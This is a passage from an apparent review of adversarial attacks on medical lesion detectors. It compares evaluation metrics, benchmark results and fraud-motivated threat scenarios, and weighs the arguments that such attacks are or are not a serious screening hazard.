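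Localisation errors probably matter less in screening than the usual scoring implies. Bolya and colleagues similarly remark that detecting a tumour matters more than placing the box exactly, since a person can correct the position by hand.

"TIDE: A General Toolbox for Identifying Object Detection Errors" measures how much each type of error lowers mAP by correcting all the errors of that type and recording how much mAP rises. A wrong label is easy to correct because the label can be changed without altering the box or its score. A missed object has no box to correct, and adding one would require inventing a score. The paper finds no clear way to choose that score, so it removes missed objects from the list of real objects instead.

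### What confidence means when no box appears

When a detector misses a lesion, the screen shows no box and therefore no confidence score. A score does appear when the detector boxes a malignant mass as "benign mass, 0.95", or when it draws a false box with a score of 0.9. Papers on adversarial attacks often describe the result as a wrong answer given with high confidence, which fits these two errors but not a missed lesion.

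The network did compute scores at that location, though, and a researcher with access to them can measure confidence by taking the highest lesion score, s, among all candidates that overlap the lesion well enough, before the threshold and NMS are applied. With a threshold of 0.25, the radiologist sees no box for a lesion with s = 0.24 or one with s = 0.001, but lowering the threshold to 0.20 would recover only the first. Only the second is a "high-confidence" miss, because the model scored the lesion firmly as background. In RetinaNet or YOLOv8, this means every class score is close to zero. In YOLOv3, a near-zero objectness score is enough. SSD has a separate background class, whose score would be close to 1. These scores are not automatically probabilities, so s = 0.001 does not mean that one in a thousand such locations contains a lesion.

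An attack's stopping rule partly determines how far it pushes a lesion's confidence score below the detection threshold. The attack by Pham and colleagues stops as soon as no boxes remain, so the last candidates may have scores just below the threshold, whereas TOG's vanishing attack always runs all ten steps. A paper that counts only vanished boxes doesn't show whether a slightly lower threshold would restore them.

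Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined the hidden candidates of two everyday-object detectors on unattacked images in *What's in the Black Box?*. RetinaNet failed to detect 32.7% of the 36,335 objects in their COCO test images. They traced each failure back through the pipeline to the step that caused it, using an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a score threshold of 0.3. The table gives the share of failures by cause.

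| Cause of the failure | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| All well-placed candidates scored as background | 77.9% | 58.2% |
| A well-placed candidate passed the threshold only for a wrong class | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| A correct box existed but NMS removed it | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| No anchor or proposal fitted the object | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| The box adjustment moved the box off the object | 0.1% | 2.5% |

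"Background" in the first row means only that no class score reached 0.3, so the row mixes objects that scored just under 0.3 with objects that scored far below it. The third row contains objects that had a high score but no matching box, because NMS kept a badly fitting box that scored higher and deleted the good one. An attacker can cause this deliberately. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which raises the scores of badly fitting boxes until they replace the better ones.

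The visible type of error is a poor guide to its cause. Among RetinaNet's failures, 39.5% looked like localisation errors, with or without a wrong label, but the part of the network that adjusts the boxes caused only 0.1%. Most of the apparent localisation errors occurred because the network gave well-placed candidate boxes class scores that were too low. A box that lands beside a tumour after an attack therefore does not show that the attacker targeted the box coordinates.

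The mix of failure types also varied with the images. When a robot viewed household objects from unusual angles, misclassification became the main cause of failure, and its share of RetinaNet's failures rose by 54.6 percentage points. When robots searched underground for nine kinds of object, 94.6% of RetinaNet's failures were background errors. Searching for a few kinds of lesion in varied tissue seems closer to the underground task, but this is a guess because Miller and colleagues tested no medical detector.

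### Detectors with one lesion class

Detection failures and classification failures are fully distinct only when a detector has several lesion classes. A detector whose only class is "mass" cannot mistake a mass for another type of lesion. It can only classify each location as "mass" or background, and if it classifies a mass as background, the mass gets no box, so the classification error is also the missed detection.

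One-class detectors are a recognised kind of medical product. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), a computer-assisted detection device may detect a single type of abnormality or combine several parallel schemes, each for one type. The device is meant to direct the clinician's attention to part of an image. Software that also gives the type or severity of a disease, or the probability that a nodule is malignant, belongs to a separate category called computer-assisted diagnosis.

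The FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that marks both masses and clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) on mammograms. If the product used a separate detector for each, an attacker who wanted a mass to be marked as a microcalcification cluster would have to hide it from one detector and make the other produce a false box. In a single network with two classes, the same attack would lower the mass score and raise the microcalcification score for the same candidate box.

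The choice of classes can determine whether the same perturbation causes a detection failure or a classification failure. Suppose it makes a malignant mass look benign to two detectors. The first has the classes "malignant mass" and "benign mass", so it draws a box with the wrong label. The developers of the second annotated only malignant masses, so it learned to treat benign ones as background and draws no box. The first detector would also show nothing if its software displayed only boxes labelled "malignant mass". An evaluation of missed lesions should therefore start with the boxes displayed to the reader.

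### Two attacks with the same recall

A common measure can hide the difference between the two failures. In an invented example, a detector with several lesion classes receives images that contain ten lesions. Attack A mostly changes the predicted labels, attack B mostly makes the detector miss lesions, and neither adds boxes elsewhere.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions with a box | 9 | 3 |
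| Lesions with a correctly labelled box | 3 | 3 |
| Lesions with a wrong label | 6 | 0 |
| Missed lesions | 1 | 7 |
| Class-correct recall | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Class-blind recall | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| Correct labels among boxed lesions | 3/9 | 3/3 |

Class-correct recall, which counts a lesion only if its label is right, is 0.3 under both attacks, so it does not distinguish missed lesions from mislabeled ones. Class-blind recall ignores the label and is 0.9 under A, which hid one lesion, and 0.3 under B, which hid seven. Class-correct recall equals class-blind recall multiplied by the share of boxed lesions with correct labels (0.9 × 0.33 for A and 0.3 × 1.00 for B).

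mAP can even rank the attacks the wrong way round for screening. A wrongly labelled box counts as a false detection for the class it names, so A adds six false detections and B adds none. If the same three lesions keep their correct labels and the order of their scores, mAP cannot be higher under A, and it is lower if a wrongly labelled box outranks a correct one of the same class. A reader of the mAP figures could then conclude that A did more damage, although it left six more lesions marked.

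Reported success rates are not directly comparable because each paper defines success differently. According to Winter and colleagues, the paper on EBAD, a mislabelling attack, counted an image as a success if the chosen object received the target label with an IoU above 0.3. The ShiftAttack paper counted an object as a success if no correct box remained on it but a false box with the same label lay nearby.

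### The 2026 benchmark and its two extra measures

Winter and colleagues built their benchmark to compare attacks under the same conditions. They tested seven detectors trained on COCO photographs of everyday objects, including YOLOv3, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They left out patches and physical attacks because the changes these make are hard to measure on the same scale as a faint change to the whole image. The benchmark also covers adversarial training and the transfer of attacks between detectors.

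Of the four attacks, EBAD and CAA are designed to change labels. CAA also exploits an object's context, such as which other objects usually appear near it. OSFD distorts the features that the network relies on without targeting a particular outcome, so objects may vanish, change labels or appear where none exist. Phantom Sponges, the universal perturbation by Shapira and colleagues, is designed to add false boxes while keeping the real ones.

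Besides mAP, the benchmark has two measures, which its designers based partly on the work of Bolya and colleagues:

- APloc is average precision after merging all the classes into one, so a box on an object counts as correct whatever its label.
- CSR, the classification success ratio, takes the highest-scoring well-placed box on each real object and checks its label. It is the number of objects with a correct label divided by the number of all real objects.

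The results below are for YOLOv3, which the attackers had access to while computing the perturbations. Drops are relative to the clean value, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% drop.

| Attack | APloc | Drop in APloc | CSR | Drop in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | – | 85.8% | – |
| EBAD | 64.1% | 19.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |
| CAA | 38.1% | 52.1% | 27.6% | 67.8% |
| OSFD | 5.2% | 93.5% | 25.6% | 70.2% |
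| Phantom Sponges | 71.6% | 10.1% | 76.0% | 11.4% |

Under EBAD, CSR falls much further than APloc, as one would expect from a mislabelling attack. Average precision cannot exceed the share of objects found, so YOLOv3 must still have boxed at least 64.1% of the objects. Only 42.0% had the right label on their best box, so at least 22% of all objects were boxed but mislabelled. This is good evidence that an attacker can make a detector mislabel everyday objects without hiding most of them.

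OSFD's figures are harder to interpret. CSR shows that at least 25.6% of the objects still had a well-placed, correctly labelled box, even though APloc was only 5.2%. APloc can be so much lower only if false or duplicate boxes outranked many of the real ones. In an extreme invented case, a detector boxes all ten lesions in a test set but also draws 90 false boxes with higher scores. Precision is 1/91 at the first lesion and 10/100 at the tenth, so APloc is about 6% even though the detector found every lesion.

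APloc can also fail to reflect false boxes. The Phantom Sponges attack raises the scores of empty candidate boxes only up to the confidence threshold, so many of its false boxes probably rank below the real ones, where they barely lower average precision. A radiologist would still see every box above the threshold.

CSR has the opposite weakness. Its denominator includes objects that have no box, so hiding an object lowers CSR by the same amount as relabelling it, although Winter and colleagues describe the metric as independent of localisation failures. In the earlier example, CSR would be 0.3 for both attacks. Dividing by the number of boxed objects instead would isolate labelling errors. The definition of CSR also sets no confidence threshold, so the ratio could include boxes that a clinic would never display.

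APloc and CSR together do not show how many objects the detector missed. EBAD could have made YOLOv3 miss anywhere from zero to 35.9% of objects, and OSFD anywhere from zero to 74.4%. Class-blind recall at a stated threshold would have determined these shares.

For screening, the benchmark's most important gap is the lack of a dedicated vanishing attack, which is designed to make objects disappear. Winter and colleagues wanted recent attacks with public code and found none of this type. They considered TOG, which has a vanishing version, but excluded it because its perturbations transferred poorly, even between two implementations of YOLOv3. They report only mAP for that version, so there is no APloc or CSR result for a vanishing attack.

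The attacks also had different limits on how much they could change an image. In these tests, EBAD could change any pixel by up to 30 of 255 levels. CAA's parameter limits each step instead of the total change, and OSFD's images differed from the originals by at most 7 levels. A smaller maximum change is not always less visible. LPIPS measures visual difference using a neural network's internal features, and higher scores mean a greater difference. OSFD scored 0.19, while a weaker EBAD attack with a limit of 10 levels scored 0.11.

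The published APloc and CSR values for FCOS, a one-stage detector, are identical to those for Mask R-CNN in every column, although the two models' mAP values differ. This looks like a copying error, and the values need correcting before anyone relies on them. It does not affect the YOLOv3 figures.

### Which measure screening needs

The most useful measure of an attack on a screening detector is the detector's sensitivity at a fixed rate of false boxes, ignoring class labels. Labels should be ignored because a mislabeled lesion is still marked for the reader. Mislabeling may still do harm, but that needs a separate measure, such as the share of boxed cancers with correct labels.

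The measure has to include the rate of false boxes because an attack that adds many boxes, as one version of TOG's fabrication attack does, can leave sensitivity unchanged or even raise it. The number of marks also affects the reader, and the FDA lists it among the factors that clinical performance may depend on.

To test a detector at a fixed threshold, the evaluator should choose the threshold that gives the desired rate of false boxes on clean images of healthy people, keep it during the attack, and report both the sensitivity and the new rate of false boxes. Choosing a new threshold on the attacked images would hide some failures, because the FROC curve, like mAP, depends only on the order of the scores.

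Medical researchers already use most of this measure for clean images. *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases* (2022) follows the scoring of CAMELYON16, a competition on microscope slides. It averages lesion sensitivity at six false-detection rates, from one per four slides to eight per slide, and counts false detections only on slides without metastases. This suits screening, where most people are healthy. *Gravity Network for end-to-end small lesion detection* (2023) summarises the FROC curve up to ten false detections per image. That would be 40 on a four-image mammogram, so much of the summary would describe settings that no screening clinic is likely to accept.

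An evaluator can also fix the sensitivity and report the false boxes. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, gives polyp detection in colonoscopy at a predefined sensitivity of 0.95 as an example. An evaluator can choose a threshold this way on clean video, but should then keep it when testing the attacked detector, for the same reason as before.

The result also depends on how scores are averaged. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) distinguishes between pooling all the lesions in a data set and averaging per-image scores. Under the second method, an image with one lesion has as much weight as an image with five, and an image without lesions has no defined sensitivity. Nearly all screening images have no lesions, so it is simpler to pool lesions for sensitivity and count false boxes on healthy examinations separately.

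Sensitivity per lesion and per patient can differ under the same attack. Suppose ten lesions belong to seven women, of whom four have one lesion and three have two. An attack hides three lesions, so sensitivity per lesion is 70%. If it hides one lesion in each of the women who have two, the detector still marks a lesion in all seven women, and sensitivity per patient is 100%. If it hides the only lesion in three women, the detector marks a lesion in four of the seven, and sensitivity per patient is 57%.

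A per-patient performance figure should require a box on a real lesion. A common shortcut instead scores each image by its highest-scoring box and computes an ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for whole images. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that this curve is the same whether a model finds every lesion or only one, provided the highest score is equal. The curve also ignores where the boxes are. An attacker could hide a tumour scored at 0.80, place a false box with the same score elsewhere in the breast, and leave the curve unchanged. The curve is still informative for triage, because the examination would keep its place in the queue, but the radiologist would find the mark on healthy tissue.

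## The case that attacks on lesion detectors are a serious hazard

The best-known argument that adversarial attacks threaten medicine starts from fraud. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that many people in health care have a financial reason to deceive its software, and that some of them already shape the records it receives. The article builds on a longer preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), which includes experiments on three medical classifiers. Neither tests a lesion detector, so applying the argument to screening takes some extra steps.

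### Who would gain from a wrong result

In the United States, some medical providers submit billing codes for more expensive services than they performed, and insurers use software to detect this fraud. Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. They expect this manipulation and the efforts to detect it to extend to images as insurers start to demand them as proof.

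Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier rates the photograph as malignant. A dishonest clinic could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could respond by checking that the image belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. The clinic could then send the right patient's photograph with a perturbation added. The image would pass the identity check, and an auditor would see an ordinary mole. The preprint cites a Florida dermatologist as evidence of how far some doctors go. He received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

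Drug companies might also have a motive. Regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms judge whether a treatment worked, for instance by measuring tumours on chest scans. A company could perturb only the scans taken after treatment, so that the tumours seem to have shrunk. Similarly, if an insurer had to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could perturb the mildly positive images to pay for fewer operations.

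The introduction to *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) mentions an attacker who wants to cause disruption through misdiagnosis. The *Science* article does not discuss sabotage.

The table translates these motives into the errors a lesion detector would have to make.

| Attacker | Aim | Error needed |
|---|---|---|
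| Clinic paid per procedure | Justify a biopsy, scan or operation | False box, or a benign lesion labelled malignant |
| Insurer | Pay for fewer procedures | Missed detection, especially in mild cases |
| Company running a drug trial | Make tumours appear to shrink | Missed detection or smaller boxes after treatment |
| Saboteur | Cause misdiagnosis | Any, with missed cancers probably the most harmful |

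Payment for procedures, the motive that the two papers develop most fully, is a reason to add false boxes. The proposed motives for hiding a cancer are either less common or more speculative. Motives also depend on how a country pays for care. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that their financial examples come from the American fee-for-service model, although they think the vulnerability matters more widely. A public screening programme that pays a fixed sum per examination would give its clinics little reason to invent lesions.

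The March 2019 *Science* article states that no real attack of this kind on medical software was known at the time. The later experimental papers discussed below use hypothetical cases and report no real attack. The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence of safety, since a successful attack would leave an image that looks unaltered, and a clinic that saw the wrong result would probably blame an ordinary software error. It is also consistent with the escalation argument, which holds that a clinic has no reason to compute perturbations while cruder fraud still works, or before a payer lets software decide.

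### Where someone could alter the image

An attacker has to change the pixels before they reach the detector. In a typical hospital, the scanner sends images to a central archive, where the detector's software collects them. Copies may then go to an insurer, a trial sponsor or another hospital. Anyone who can replace the file at one of these points can add a perturbation. The fraud scenarios are realistic in this respect because the clinic, the insurer and the trial company would all handle the images legitimately, whereas a saboteur would usually have to break in first.

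Some attacks take place before the image exists as a file. The preprint describes an eye doctor who sticks a small printed pattern on the camera lens so that a third party's software reads every image as diseased. This patch attack is not a faint perturbation, but it would defeat any check that only looks for changes made after capture. Tilting the camera might also work. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which rotating an image to a chosen angle was enough to fool a classifier, and they note that a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle.

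The preprint also gives several technical reasons why medicine may be easier to attack than other fields:

- Hospitals take images in standard positions and exposures. A perturbation against a self-driving car has to survive changes in distance, angle and light, which some researchers have taken as grounds for not worrying about it. A perturbation in a medical file reaches the network almost as the attacker left it.
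- Many published medical models start from the same few pretrained networks, which gives an attacker a good surrogate. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 have a similar position among published one-stage medical detectors.
- Specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. An attacker who perturbs only borderline images can make the fraud hard to prove, even if an expert reviews every case.
- Hospitals update their software slowly. As late as 2013, most American hospitals still used a disease-coding system published in 1978, so a known weakness could remain in use for years.

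The first of these arguments is the most convincing for mammography and CT. It is weaker for live colonoscopy, where the camera moves and the attacker would have to alter the video in real time.

The danger also depends on whether anyone looks at the image after the software does. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's interpretation, and both papers see this as a sign of where medicine is heading. The equivalent in screening is a detector that acts as sole reader or sends apparently normal examinations to the back of the queue. The *Science* article argues that regulators might do more harm than good by keeping vulnerable systems off the market, given how much the systems could improve care.

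### What attacks did to medical classifiers

Three groups have measured how far a white-box attack lowers the accuracy of medical classifiers. Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both used ResNet-50, a common network, to detect diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lungs and melanoma. *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) used VGG16, another common network, to separate cancerous from non-cancerous lesions in images of 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions.

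| Study | Images | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson | Retina | 0.02 | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Finlayson | Chest X-ray | 0.02 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Finlayson | Skin | 0.02 | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Ma | Retina | 1/255 | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Ma | Chest X-ray | 1/255 | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Ma | Skin | 1/255 | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| Joel | Lung nodules, CT | 0.004 | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| Joel | Breast lesions, mammograms | 0.004 | 76.4% | 23.9% |
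| Joel | Brain lesions, MRI | 0.004 | 93.6% | 6.4% |

The first six rows are results for PGD. If intensities run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 is about five grey levels in an 8-bit image, and an ε of 0.004 is about one.

Joel's figures probably understate the attack's success, and the larger drop for MRI probably doesn't mean that MRI is far more fragile than CT. With only two classes, an attack that reversed every answer would make only the originally wrong answers correct. Accuracy under attack would then equal the clean error rate, which is 24.6% for CT, 23.6% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI. The reported figures are within about one percentage point of these. The attack probably pushed each image away from the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was right, and succeeded almost every time. The MRI model's accuracy fell furthest because it had been the highest.

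This study is the closest of the three to lesion detection, because each image was a crop around a lesion that someone had already located. A detector's classification head makes a similar judgement at every candidate box. But the classifier only judged whether each lesion was malignant, so the experiment could not show whether an attack would stop a detector from finding it.

The black-box results vary more. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues computed perturbations on a separately trained copy of each network and applied them to the original. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. These are serious failures, but the attacker knew which architecture to copy, which someone attacking a commercial product might not know.

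The same preprint tested visible patches, which lowered accuracy below 10% on all three tasks, even in the black-box setting. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches cut from real images that the classifier rated most strongly as the wrong class. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image does not explain most of the drop.

These networks are old, but newer work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that perturbations with an ε of 0.021 made a three-class chest X-ray classifier misdiagnose COVID-19 and other images. Both this paper and the 2018 preprint describe their perturbations as invisible, but the researchers judged this by inspecting their own images, not with a test involving radiologists.

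### Whether medical images are easier to attack than photographs

Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that medical classifiers are more fragile than classifiers of everyday photographs. Their attacks succeeded almost every time with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and they cite earlier work in which attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255.

The two sets of attacks are not directly comparable. The attacks on photographs were targeted, so they succeeded only if the network gave one particular wrong answer, whereas Ma's attacks counted any error as a success. With two classes, only one wrong answer is possible. The chest X-ray classifier was also weak before any attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 94%, but its AUC (the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect) was only 61%, compared with 94% for the 2018 preprint's classifier on a similar task.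 Because the chest X-ray classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, attacks on it are weak evidence of how a good classifier would perform under attack.

Joel and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same type of network on medical and non-medical images and attacking both in the same way. With PGD and an ε of 0.002, accuracy fell by 48 percentage points on CT scans and 49 on mammograms. It fell by only 4 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and by 0.05 points on handwritten digits.

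Image size may account for part of this gap, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change at the same ε. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so if the lesion crops were larger when they entered the network, they would be easier to attack regardless of their medical content. Joel's normalisation also makes the comparison uncertain, because scaling each dataset by its own variance could make the same ε correspond to different numbers of grey levels.

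Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility they found. The first is that medical images have fine biological texture over large areas, so the network responds to many regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. The second, which they consider more important, is that researchers take networks designed to separate a thousand kinds of object and use them for a much simpler task. Such a network can fit the training images with a loss that rises steeply around each one. To examine this, they plotted the loss as they moved images along the classifier's gradient and along the gradient of other models. The loss rose far more sharply around the medical images than around the photographs.

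If this explanation is right, it should apply to many lesion detectors. A single-class mass detector with a backbone pretrained on everyday photographs is also a large network doing a narrow task. But the plots show only that steep losses and fragility occur together. A better test would be to train small and large networks on the same medical images and compare the ε needed to fool each.

Ma also tested whether more diagnoses make a classifier easier to attack. At an ε of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16.3% with two chest X-ray classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Under PGD it was 0.56%, 0.30% and 0.08%, which are too close to zero for the differences to mean much. These attacks change each pixel by less than one grey level, so saving the picture as an 8-bit file would round the changes away, but a 12-bit mammogram or CT file could store them.

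Another result in the same study weakens the case for alarm. A second model, trained to recognise attacked images from the classifier's internal features, separated them from clean ones with an AUC above 98% for every attack and every type of image. A version trained on one attack also recognised the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the perturbations draw the network's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant regions, which produces unusual internal features. However, the attacker in these tests did not try to evade the second model, and the researchers suggest that future attacks could exploit the diseased area and produce features that look more normal. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* also found that smaller perturbations were harder to recognise in cancer images.

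### Whether fragility matters without an attacker

Some researchers consider these results important even if nobody ever attacks a hospital. Joel and colleagues treat adversarial images mainly as a test of stability. They measured how much perturbation was needed to change the classifier's prediction for each image, removed the 20% of images that needed the least, and tested the original model on the rest. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI.

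For CT, these figures give an accuracy of 75.4% on all images and 81.3% on the 80% that remained, so accuracy on the removed fifth was (75.4 − 0.8 × 81.3) / 0.2 = 52%, about as good as a coin toss. The same calculation gives roughly 62% for mammograms and 73% for MRI. The classifier therefore often fails on easily attacked images even without an attack. This may only mean that the images it misclassifies and the images that are easy to attack both lie close to the boundary between the classes. The classifier's ordinary confidence score might identify them just as well.

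A bolder argument is that adversarial perturbations could arise naturally. Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, suggest that dirt on an endoscope's lens or metal artefacts in a CT scan might sometimes act like an attack. Finlayson and colleagues, however, say that the noise they computed has almost no chance of arising by accident. They are surely right about faint noise, since random changes mostly cancel out. Dirt and metal make larger, structured changes that can certainly cause errors, but a detector's response to these changes doesn't show how it would respond to a computed perturbation.

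### An attack on a detector for endoscopy

Of these studies, Qi's paper comes closest to attacking a lesion detector, because one of its three experiments attacked a medical network that draws boxes. However, the boxes mark artefacts, which are image flaws such as motion blur, overexposed areas and bright reflections, so missing one does not mean missing a disease. The images came from EAD-2019, a collection of 2,500 frames from endoscopy videos with seven types of artefact.

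The detector was a "multi-scale booster" that Shao and colleagues designed in 2019 to find suspicious lesions on CT slices. It adds attention modules to a feature pyramid network, a backbone that combines feature maps at several scales. The one-stage detector RetinaNet uses a feature pyramid, but so do many two-stage detectors, and Qi and colleagues do not say which type theirs is. In their comparison with DAG, they describe DAG as working on proposals from the detection network, which suggests a two-stage design, but they may have used "proposal" loosely for any candidate box.

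All attacks in the table had full access to the model and used ten steps with an ε of 0.01. SMIA, the paper's own method, raises the loss as PGD does, but also favours perturbations that have the same effect after slight blurring.

| Attack | mAP | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| FGSM, repeated | 17.3% | 6.8% |
| PGD | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| DAG | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| SMIA | 3.5% | 4.8% |

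SMIA and DAG both reduced mAP to 0.01% in 25 steps, and to about 15% in ten steps with half the perturbation budget. The detector was therefore vulnerable to changes of two or three grey levels out of 255, assuming intensities from 0 to 1.

These figures don't show how many artefacts the detector missed, because the paper reports mAP but not sensitivity at a fixed confidence threshold. The clean mAP of 43.4% also suggests that the task was difficult and that many correct boxes may have had low scores even before the attack.

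### Tests on actual lesion detectors

A researcher could settle the matter by training YOLOv8 or RetinaNet on polyps, nodules or breast masses, running a vanishing attack within a stated ε, and reporting sensitivity and false boxes before and after the attack at the same threshold. There seems to be no well-known published experiment of this kind, though less prominent ones may exist, particularly for fractures or mammograms.

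The closest work with a one-stage lesion detector concerns false boxes, which mark a lesion where there is none. *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise in many small steps, to create pictures of bowel lining without polyps. At each step, the method adjusts the picture to make a trained polyp detector more likely to report a polyp. The researchers then add these pictures to the training data of YOLO and the transformer-based detector DETR to train both detectors to ignore such tissue.

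Doubling the step size from 0.001 to 0.002 raised the paper's measure of success in producing false positives from 0.18 to 0.68 on Kvasir, a public collection of polyp images, and from 0.22 to 0.65 on a private one. This is decent evidence that a polyp detector's gradients can be used to find tissue that triggers a false detection. The method does not make a small change to a real patient's image, so it has no ε to compare with other attacks. The experiment also does not test whether an attacker could hide a polyp.

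The overview of earlier research in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* includes a 2020 study of CT and X-ray images with YOLO among its models. The overview lists a best attack performance of 91% for the whole study, but does not specify whether that figure is for YOLO or what YOLO was used to detect, so it is not usable evidence about lesions.

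A recent CT experiment gives some reason to doubt that locating an object is as easy to disrupt as identifying it. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested a network that stands in for a human reader when engineers choose scanner settings. One part identifies a faint object and another gives its position. A simple gradient attack with an ε of 0.01 caused misidentification without a visible change. Localisation was less sensitive to very small perturbations, but attacks on it succeeded up to about 42% of the time at moderate ones. However, this network takes the position from the strongest part of a heat map, so the attack moves the mark instead of deleting it. A one-stage detector can miss a lesion just because the lesion's score drops, which makes it more like the part of this network that identifies objects.

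The indirect evidence still suggests that lesion detectors are vulnerable. One-stage detectors of everyday objects lost nearly all their mAP at 8/255, and classifiers of cropped lesions failed almost completely at about 1/255. A lesion detector uses the same kind of architecture on the same kind of image, and none of the experiments points to a property that would protect it. An ordinary YOLOv8 polyp or mass detector, trained without any defence, would probably lose most of its sensitivity if an attacker had its weights and could use perturbations of up to 8/255. The evidence does not support a specific figure for the loss or a smallest ε at which it begins, and it is weaker still for an attacker who does not know the model.

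### One-stage and two-stage detectors compared

The hazard would be particularly serious for one-stage detectors if they are easier to attack than two-stage ones. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) concludes that they are, because smaller patches were enough to fool the one-stage detectors in its experiments with everyday images. However, this result may not carry over from patches to faint changes across the whole image.

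For perturbations, the gap between one-stage and two-stage detectors seems to depend on the attack. Pham and colleagues report almost the same success rate on both for their own method, 93.25% on one-stage and 92.47% on two-stage detectors. For DAG and UEA, they report rates above 90% on one-stage detectors and lower rates on two-stage detectors. The DAG result is odd because its original formula depends on region proposals. Clean mAP also differs, at about 68% to 70% for the two older attacks and 25% to 28% for Pham's, so the three attacks were not tested under the same conditions. The comparison within Pham's own method is more reliable, though it has no fixed ε, and high success rates on both detector types could hide a difference in how much distortion each required.

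One small counterexample is that the black-box attack in *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) could not be applied to SSD, a one-stage detector. The paper does show results for three other one-stage detectors (RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv8) and for Faster R-CNN, so this looks like a limitation of one method with one model. It provides little evidence about one-stage or two-stage detectors in general.

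Compared with one-stage detectors, two-stage detectors might make real lesions easier to hide but false ones harder to add. A two-stage detector reports a lesion only if it passes both stages, so an attacker can hide a real lesion at either stage but has to get a false one through both. If this reasoning is right, a single ranking of the two families would be misleading.

Published comparisons do not justify choosing a two-stage lesion detector for its robustness. They all use everyday objects, and they fall short of a fair experiment in several respects. A fair experiment would give one-stage and two-stage detectors the same backbone and training images, set them to the same rate of false boxes, design an attack for each detector, and find the smallest perturbation size ε that hides each lesion.

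## The case that worst-case attacks say little about screening safety

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the detector's weights, and the perturbed image entered the network exactly as computed. Both conditions would be hard to achieve in a hospital. Sceptics argue that the danger shrinks greatly without them, and that screening programmes miss lesions far more often for other reasons.

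### What an attacker in a hospital would need

Anyone who can replace an image file before it reaches the detector could also delete the examination, swap two patients' images or paint normal tissue over the tumour. None of this requires knowledge of the detector, and a swapped or painted image could mislead a radiologist too. In *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) consider deliberate attacks unlikely in medical imaging and instead test models against faults in image acquisition.

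The attacker also needs the detector or a close copy of it. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, call access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic. Highton and colleagues say that even buyers of commercial products get little information about the architecture or training data. The perturbation then has to survive the software's image processing, such as cropping, resizing, contrast adjustment and compression.

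These are good reasons to doubt that a saboteur would use perturbations. They are weaker for billing fraud, where the clinic already controls the file and a swapped image could fail an identity check. Attackers can also get the model more easily when the product is widely sold. If a company installs the same weights in every hospital, one leaked copy gives an attacker white-box access to the detector in all of them.

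### How often random changes cause errors

An adversarial test looks for the worst perturbation within a budget. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that it is more practical to ask how often random changes cause an error. They define the probabilistic robustness of an image x as

R(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), for a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

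Here f gives the classifier's label, y is the true label, and γ limits the size of the change δ, as ε does for attacks. The researcher chooses the distribution of δ to represent a change that occurs in practice, such as blur. An R of 0.99 means that 1% of the random changes cause an error.

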